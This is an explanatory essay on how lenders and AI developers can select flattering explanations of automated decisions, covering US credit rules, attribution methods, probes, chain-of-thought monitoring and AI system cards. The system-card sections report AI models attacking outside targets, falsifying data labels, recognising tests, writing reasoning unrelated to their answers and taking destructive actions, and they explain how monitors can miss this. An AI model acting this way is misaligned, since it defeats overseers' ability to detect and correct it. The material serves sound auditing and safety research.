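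The CFPB does not require any single method of choosing the reasons, and it describes two acceptable ones. Both find the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. A lender may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

 

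The two averages can differ widely. An invented lender with a pass mark of 60 refuses an applicant who scores 35.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 32 | 12 | 36 | 16 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 20 | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Postcode | 5 | 10 | 5 | 25 | 20 |

If the notice has room for two reasons, the first method gives income and credit history, while the second gives postcode and income. A lender that wants to avoid mentioning postcodes can choose the first. The ban on omitting a principal reason doesn't prevent this, because the method determines which reasons count as principal. The lender also has a choice of reference data, because it may calculate the averages either while developing the system or while using it.

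An auditor can ask the lender to run both methods on the same refusals and count how often postcode appears on one list but not the other. The auditor should also check whether each refusal was based on the score or made by a loan officer. If the lender refused an applicant because of her score, the reasons must come from the score, but if she passed the score and a loan officer refused her, they must come from what the officer reviewed. In that second case, a SHAP chart of the model would not explain the refusal.

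### Unequal outcomes after the 2026 rule change

Until 2026, Regulation B also recognised disparate impact, which makes a lender liable for a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, even unintentionally. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that a final rule published on April 22, 2026 expressly removes this "effects test" from July 21. It lists two other changes, to the rules on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups and on discouraging applicants, but none to the duty to give reasons. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB had already told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

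The courts may yet reverse the change. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington in May, arguing that the statute itself permits disparate-impact claims. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments are scheduled to run until January 12, 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward Under Lengthy Summary Judgment*. On October 29, Rouzer (2026), writing for the plaintiffs' side, announced a second suit in Massachusetts in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. In November, when the rule was still in force, Perera (2026) reported in *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law* that the CFPB was urging the Washington judge to uphold it.

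Even if the plaintiffs win, lenders may escape liability for what they did in the meantime. ECOA protects anyone who acts in good faith on an official rule that a court later strikes down. National Law Review's *ECOA’s Safe Harbor* argues that a court would probably apply this protection, although it is unclear what good faith would require of a lender.

The postcode rule in the invented town accepts 90% of one group and 10% of the other. That gap could support a case against the bank under the effects test, but the amended rule requires a claimant to show that the bank treated the groups differently on purpose, for instance by choosing postcodes as a stand-in for race. Evidence about which features a model uses, and why, now matters more in American credit cases, and a lender has more to gain from an explanation that leaves out a feature that could be used against it.

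The auditor should still record acceptance rates, because they are easy to calculate, the rule may not last, and ECOA is not the only law that applies. Mondaq noted when the CFPB issued the rule that disparate-impact liability remained in force under the Fair Housing Act.

### The argument against relying on the provider's explanation

The European and American rules assume that an explanation helps the person who receives it. Bordt and colleagues dispute this for explanations that a provider generates after the decision and chooses itself. They find that the legal duties have two purposes, to build trust and to let people contest the decision or do better next time. Both purposes depend on the explanation being true.

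People come to trust experts by testing their explanations over many encounters, and experts have a reason to be truthful because a false explanation could lose them that trust. A rejected applicant may deal with the bank only once and cannot test its explanation, so the bank has little to lose by giving a convenient one. A false explanation won't help the applicant with her next application.

A court could in principle punish false explanations as it punishes false testimony, but Bordt and colleagues argue that while testimony can be checked against what happened, a complicated model has no single true reason for its output. In one of their simulations, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions about diabetes patients, yet their SHAP explanations differed for a patient on whom they agreed. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were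 hard to distinguish from those of a model trained on random labels, which had 36% accuracy. A judge given only these explanations would struggle to tell whether a model had learned anything, let alone whether it was fair.

They also found that advice to applicants can depend on the model. In the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model also worked for another that had made the same decision. An applicant might follow the bank's advice for two years and then be rejected because the bank had replaced its model.

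Full disclosure would not remove the difficulty. An examiner with the code and training data can check that the bank ran SHAP correctly. But the network design also affects the explanation, and if the bank says it chose a design because it predicted well, she has no standard for saying that another design was the right one. Bordt and colleagues want legislators to state what each duty is meant to achieve, and examiners to test decisions directly. If the public is unwilling to leave the company any discretion, the researchers see no solution except to ban black boxes for that purpose and require models that people can read or that are constrained in some other way.

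### Why the duty to explain is still worth keeping

Testing a model directly is the better way to look for discrimination, but a refused applicant usually can't query the bank's model, so she has to rely on the bank's explanation. If the notice names a factor, she has a reason to check whether the bank recorded it correctly. If the bank gives a general rule, she may be able to disprove it with a single counterexample.

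The two sides' interests also overlap more in some cases than in others. Martens and colleagues imagine an applicant who would have got the loan with \$200 more income. She would see this immediately in a counterfactual explanation, but it would be hard to find in a SHAP list of 100 features. A bank that wants her as a customer has good reason to tell her, and she can use the information even if the bank chose the explanation method.

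A legal duty to explain also puts the company on record. Because *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires an account of what the company "actually applied", a false account breaches the GDPR even if no one can prove discrimination. Bordt and colleagues therefore make a much stronger case against accepting an explanation as proof of fairness than against requiring one. An auditor can treat the explanation as a claim by an interested party and look for decisions that contradict it.

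### What companies have been seen to do

Bordt and colleagues ran their simulations on public datasets, and most of the experiments on scaffolded models, surrogates and biased samples used public datasets too. These studies show what a company could do. Martens and colleagues' example of a bank that withholds the explanation "if your gender was male" is also hypothetical.

In CK's case, the Vienna court saw clear indications that Dun & Bradstreet had given her false information. The score it disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, but the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not decide whether the information was false, but it said that if the two results differed, the agency had to explain the procedure behind the real one.

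That is an alleged mismatch between an explanation and a decision, not fairwashing by choice of method. Nothing in the judgment suggests that the agency compared attribution methods or tried to hide a sensitive feature. Meta's reported deletion of scam advertisements that Japanese regulators were likely to find is closer to giving false answers in an audit. The data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues surveyed did choose between conflicting explanations, often by personal rules of thumb, but that isn't evidence that they meant to deceive.

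CK had reason to question the explanation because it visibly contradicted the decision. A bank that tries six attribution methods and reports the one that ranks sex lowest creates no such contradiction. The applicant sees one correct calculation, and the bank's files may contain no record of the other five. If an auditor later finds that another method ranks sex first, the bank can point out that methods often disagree even when used honestly, and that it was legally free to choose among them.

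A lack of public cases would therefore be weak evidence about how common the practice is. Suppose that 100 lenders picked their methods to hide a sensitive feature, and that each had an independent 1% chance of exposure. The probability that none would be exposed is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Someone who thought it equally likely that 100 lenders did this or that none did should lower the probability that they did only from 50% to 27% after hearing of no cases. If each lender had a 5% chance of exposure, it should fall from 50% to less than 1%. Rules that made lenders record every run, or commit to a method in advance, would raise the chance of exposure and make a lack of cases more informative.

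## Judging explanations of large AI systems supplied by their developers

An auditor of a bank's scoring model usually wants to know about one input from a fixed list. A large language model takes in and produces text, and its developer may make a much broader claim about it, such as that it doesn't deceive its users. The developer also supplies most of the evidence, typically in a system card, which describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

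### What carries over from loan models

Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have no separate field for race or sex. If a bank uses one to assess applications written in plain English, an applicant's sex may show in her first name, a pronoun or a mention of maternity leave. An auditor can still submit the same application twice with only the name changed, but the model chooses its words partly at random, so a single pair of results is weak evidence. If the model rejects the application 30% of the time under one name and 40% under the other, the auditor needs about 350 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The auditor should also try many names, because a name can suggest age or class as well as sex.

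The bank can also slant an attribution in a new way, by choosing whether to report scores for tokens or for whole words. Suppose the model splits an unusual name into three tokens that score 0.2 each, while the single token for income scores 0.3. Income ranks first if the bank lists tokens separately, but the name ranks first, with 0.6, if the bank adds up the token scores for each word.

An auditor can't test the claim that a model doesn't deceive by changing a single input. She has to decide what counts as deception, since Bob would have passed a test for false statements alone. She must also choose which situations to test, and a clean result applies only to those. If she finds no deception in 300 independent runs, she can be 95% confident only that the rate in those situations is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a model that gives a million answers a day would still give 10,000 deceptive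 ones.

### Disagreement among attribution methods for text

Researchers once hoped to explain language models using attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each token when it processes the others. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), Pruthi and colleagues trained models to put little attention on words that reveal gender while still using them to make predictions. Earlier critics had found alternative weights that gave the same predictions, but they substituted these weights after training, so the model itself would never have produced them. Pruthi and colleagues' models produced the misleading weights themselves, and people found them believable. The study is now mainly of historical interest because developers have turned to other methods.

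Token attribution is still in use, and its methods still give conflicting results. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tests six of them on two classifiers based on BERT, an older language model. One task used artificial sequences of full stops and commas, which have no meaning that could justify favouring particular tokens. The attributions were systematically biased, which means a method may favour certain words or positions in the text whatever the model does. If a method favours the start of a text and an applicant's name comes first, the name will get a high score even if the model doesn't use it. An auditor can check for this by moving the name to the end.

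Text generation adds a problem that classifiers don't have, because each new token depends on both the prompt and the tokens the model has already written. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) warns of a "self-attribution fallacy", in which people use the attribution scores of the model's own earlier words to answer a question about the prompt.

Suppose the bank's model writes a reason and then a decision. With a man's name in the application, it writes "income is adequate" 70% of the time, and with a woman's name 40% of the time. It then approves the loan if and only if it has written those words. If $x$ is the application, $r$ the reason and $y$ the decision, then

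$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,r)$$

If an attribution for the decision keeps the written reason fixed, it measures only the last factor, which doesn't depend on the name. The name therefore scores zero, although it changes the approval rate by 30 percentage points. The bank could truthfully report that the decision rested on income. To find the effect of the name, the auditor has to let the model write a new reason when the name changes.

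Some guarantees also fail on newer designs. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. Integrated gradients should produce scores that add up to the change in the model's output between a baseline and the input. *The Attribution Contract* reports a large and unstable gap between that change and the sum of the scores when the router could switch subnetworks along the path from baseline to input. Fixing the router's choices reduced the gap substantially. A developer could defend either calculation, since letting the router switch follows the model as it really runs, while fixing its choices gives scores that nearly add up.

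Developers can also prompt the model itself to identify which parts of the input mattered. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examines this for the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. It compares the features a model rated as most important with those it listed as having to change to reverse its answer. The two lists matched poorly for some models, while Claude 4.6 was more consistent. When the explanations concerned single tokens, the match was weak for every model. Because both lists come from the same model, even a perfect match would show only that they are consistent with each other.

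A related group of methods estimates which training examples influenced an answer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares 12 of them from four families, based on gradients, internal representations, text embeddings and shared words. Methods largely agreed within a family but agreed less across families, where the level of agreement varied by task. A developer that uses one gradient method to support the results of another therefore adds little independent evidence.

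### Probes, learned features and written reasoning

Token attribution concerns the input. For claims about deception, developers increasingly examine the model's internal computation or what it writes before it answers.

| Method | What it produces | What the developer chooses | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token attribution | A score for each token | Output to explain, method, baseline, grouping of tokens | Change the tokens and rerun the model |
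| Probe | A probability that a concept is present | Layer, training examples, alarm threshold | Try it on new examples from other situations |
| Learned features | A list of active features with labels | Layer, number of features, labels, which features to report | Suppress a feature and see whether the output changes |
| Written reasoning | The model's own account in words | Prompt, length limit, the monitor that reads it | Add a hint to the prompt and see whether the account mentions it |

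A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and predicts a label such as "this statement is false". It can show that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Probes also raise many false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of the deceptive answers but also flags 1% of the honest ones. Among 100,000 answers, it raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are right. The developer can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but then the probe misses more deception. An auditor who sees only that there were few alarms can't tell what threshold the developer used.

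Learned features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild the activations $h$ from a large set of directions $d_j$:

$$h\approx b+\sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and training pushes most of the strengths $a_j$ to zero, so only a few features are active at once. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's work on its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass". According to this summary, Anthropic trained the autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network and used gradient attributions to find the features that mattered causally. The developer therefore also has to choose an attribution method for features inside the model. Labeling the features requires judgment too, and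 the explanation leaves out whatever the sum fails to rebuild.

Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, is the easiest evidence to read, but it may omit factors that influenced the answer.

### The evidence in one system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concludes that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence in the alignment and monitoring sections comes from behaviour and written reasoning. OpenAI presents no results from probes or learned features in those sections, and mentions activation monitoring only as an alternative it is investigating. This leaves a gap in the evidence, but it doesn't show that OpenAI ran such tests and withheld the results.

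OpenAI designed most of the tests itself and included some by two outside organisations, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the evaluator Apollo Research.

| Test | Designer | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a planted service outside the task | OpenAI | None | 55.4% of runs |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | OpenAI | 34 of 54,218 tasks | 73 of 54,218 tasks |
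| Simulated attacks on outside targets, instructions silent on internet access | AISI | 60 of 499 runs | Not given |
| The same, with internet access more explicitly forbidden | AISI | 2 of 500 runs | Not given |
| False data labels in a simulated research task | Apollo | 17 of 10,000 runs | 36 of 100 runs |

In OpenAI's test, Astra never attacked the planted service, but in AISI's it went after outside targets in 12% of runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet. The results are compatible because the tests gave Astra different opportunities to attack. A reader who knew only OpenAI's test would still have had a more favourable impression of the model. AISI cautioned that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, so it might behave differently in a real one. To its credit, OpenAI published AISI's unfavourable result along with its own.

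OpenAI also replayed its employees' past coding tasks with both models and had a monitor judge their conduct, partly from their written reasoning. Astra received 53% fewer serious flags, a difference too large to be chance. But according to the same card, Astra's reasoning is shorter and often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. If the monitor was only 47% as likely to detect misbehavior in Astra, the two models could have misbehaved equally often. On other tasks, OpenAI found that monitors did worse on Astra than on the other model when they saw everything, and better when they saw only its actions. The decline in flags therefore probably reflects some real improvement in conduct, but the size of that improvement is uncertain.

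One of those other tests resembles the check for direct use of a sensitive feature. The researchers made a controlled change to the prompt in a set of health questions and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. The change shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, the same defect as in Bob's letter to Alice. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the change more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

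Astra can also write reasoning that has nothing to do with its answer. When researchers told it to think about anything except the question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. In reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had told it to hide anything in its ordinary work, so this doesn't prove that its usual reasoning is false, but it does make a plausible text weaker evidence than it was for earlier models. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that these results underline the need for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

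The card also reports two measurements that disagree about how realistic the simulation was. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original conversations, which suggests that the simulation was recognisable. But when another model had to pick the real conversation from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI gives more weight to the second measurement because several different models had produced the original conversations. That argument is fair, but it favours the more reassuring result. OpenAI published both, so readers can judge for themselves.

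Outsiders could check only part of this. Apollo tested for three days. It had visible reasoning and high-volume access to Astra on two of them, and no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. It found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of these signs and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. AISI couldn't complete its tests of how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent. It also received no summary of the reasoning for up to 80% of some long runs.

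OpenAI revised the card after publication, according to its change log. On September 9, it removed a chart comparing measurements of how often models reason about their graders, saying that it wanted to reduce confusion. It also renamed one of the measures. These changes may well be improvements, but an auditor should keep a copy of each version because the log doesn't reproduce the removed chart.

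*GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls several of the card's conclusions unjustified, including the conclusion that Astra cannot hide meaningful reasoning inside ordinary text. OpenAI bases this on tests in which Astra failed to work out difficult maths problems without a monitor noticing. Those failures are useful evidence about such problems, but they can't establish that Astra lacks the ability altogether.

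### What Anthropic reports from inside its models

Anthropic has published more evidence from inside its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 names three methods: sparse autoencoder features; attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output; and activation oracles, models that answer questions about another model's activations. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals. It also says its internal analyses indicate the model is aware these actions are transgressive.

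A company that only wanted flattering evidence would probably not have reported this finding. The finding still depends on how the researchers interpreted the activations. In work on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic monitored features for deception by omission and noted that the model internally conflated roleplay with deception. If a "deception" feature is active both when a model lies and when it plays a villain in a story, the auditor has to know what the model was doing before she can interpret the feature. She would also want to know how many features the researchers examined. If they tested 100,000, a test with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would flag about 100 features by chance.

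Anthropic has also had conflicting measurements. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, reports that the model mentioned more often than its recent predecessors that it might be undergoing a test, while data from Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic trusted the first result, which was the less reassuring one, so discounting one of two conflicting results isn't in itself a sign of bias. But an auditor would have more confidence in the decision if Anthropic had stated beforehand which measure would count.

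*Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* praises the card as thorough and candid, but objects that many of the evaluators were models from the same family as the one they judged. These evaluators may share its blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper also says that none of this shows that the model is unsafe. An outsider could test the objection by giving the same transcripts to judges from another company, if Anthropic released them.

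### Reporting the best of several private tests

None of these cards shows a developer trying several explanation methods and publishing the most flattering result. For AI evaluation more broadly, there is evidence of selective disclosure. It concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard whose users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with a formula in which the chance that model $i$ beats model $j$ is

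$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(s_j-s_i)/400}}$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are their scores. A lead of 100 points means that a model wins about 64% of its comparisons.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most, and Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also submitted several versions of their own to the site and found that a company could gain an advantage even when its versions were identical or nearly identical.

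LMArena, which runs the site, called the simulation flawed. It said that it publishes scores only for models that companies release, and that it isn't unfair to one company if another submits more models for testing.

Part of the dispute is about how much of the gain is luck. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high. New votes on the released model would gradually remove that gain. For ten versions to yield a 100-point gain, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, and most of that spread would probably reflect real differences between the versions. Choosing the version users prefer is ordinary product development. But the public can't interpret the score properly without knowing how many versions the company tried, and companies without the same private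 access are at a disadvantage.

A company that picks a version to please voters may also get a model that suits the leaderboard better than other uses. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) lists this among the leaderboard's risks and discusses evaluators that keep their test questions secret to prevent it. Secrecy makes a test harder to game, but outsiders then have to trust whoever runs it. An evaluator can reduce the need for trust by publishing its rules, the number of attempts per company, and its retired questions.

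The case shows that large AI companies will use private trials to choose what they publish when the rules allow it. It differs from fairwashing because the scores measured popularity and nobody hid a sensitive feature.

### Who chooses the method under the new arrangements

By December 2026, developers and governments had begun to use outside evaluators. Outside evaluators take the choice of method away from the developer only if they can choose their own tests, have enough access to run them and can publish their findings.

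Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, comes closest. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question those redactions publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. It has also promised to describe the limits on its access.

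METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It can criticise Anthropic's choice of evidence, but it starts from a document Anthropic wrote, and Anthropic decides whether it can publish the criticism.

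Anthropic also decides who the evaluators are. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Even if a firm in that position is free to choose any method, it may have a reason to avoid those likely to embarrass its client.

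OpenAI had made less visible progress by October. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which carries a CNBC report, quotes the company as saying that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, an evaluator who relies on staff to point out omitted results will learn less if those staff are afraid to talk.

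The White House accord covers more companies but leaves more undecided. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Under the timetable set in early December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the January date.

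Under this timetable the companies hire their own auditors, possibly a month before they settle the standards. The announced milestones don't specify who selects the auditor's tests or whether the results become public. If the auditor only confirms that a company followed its internal controls, the company still chooses the method. A signatory could change that by agreeing in the contract that the auditor will draw up the tests after receiving a fixed version of the model.

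So far, state laws have addressed disclosure more than the choice of method. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The public can more easily see when a developer used no outside evaluators, but the developer still chooses the assessments. A law that requires an audit has the same limitation if the auditor must judge the company against the company's own framework. To take this choice away from developers, the law would have to let the auditor or a regulator set the tests.

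Evidence from inside a model is the hardest kind for an outsider to reproduce. An evaluator can repeat a behavioural test by sending the same prompts, but repeating an analysis of learned features requires the activations, the autoencoder and the examples behind each label. Even METR has no access to Anthropic's model architecture. If that prevents its staff from training their own probes or autoencoders, they will have to judge the internal evidence with the tools Anthropic chose.
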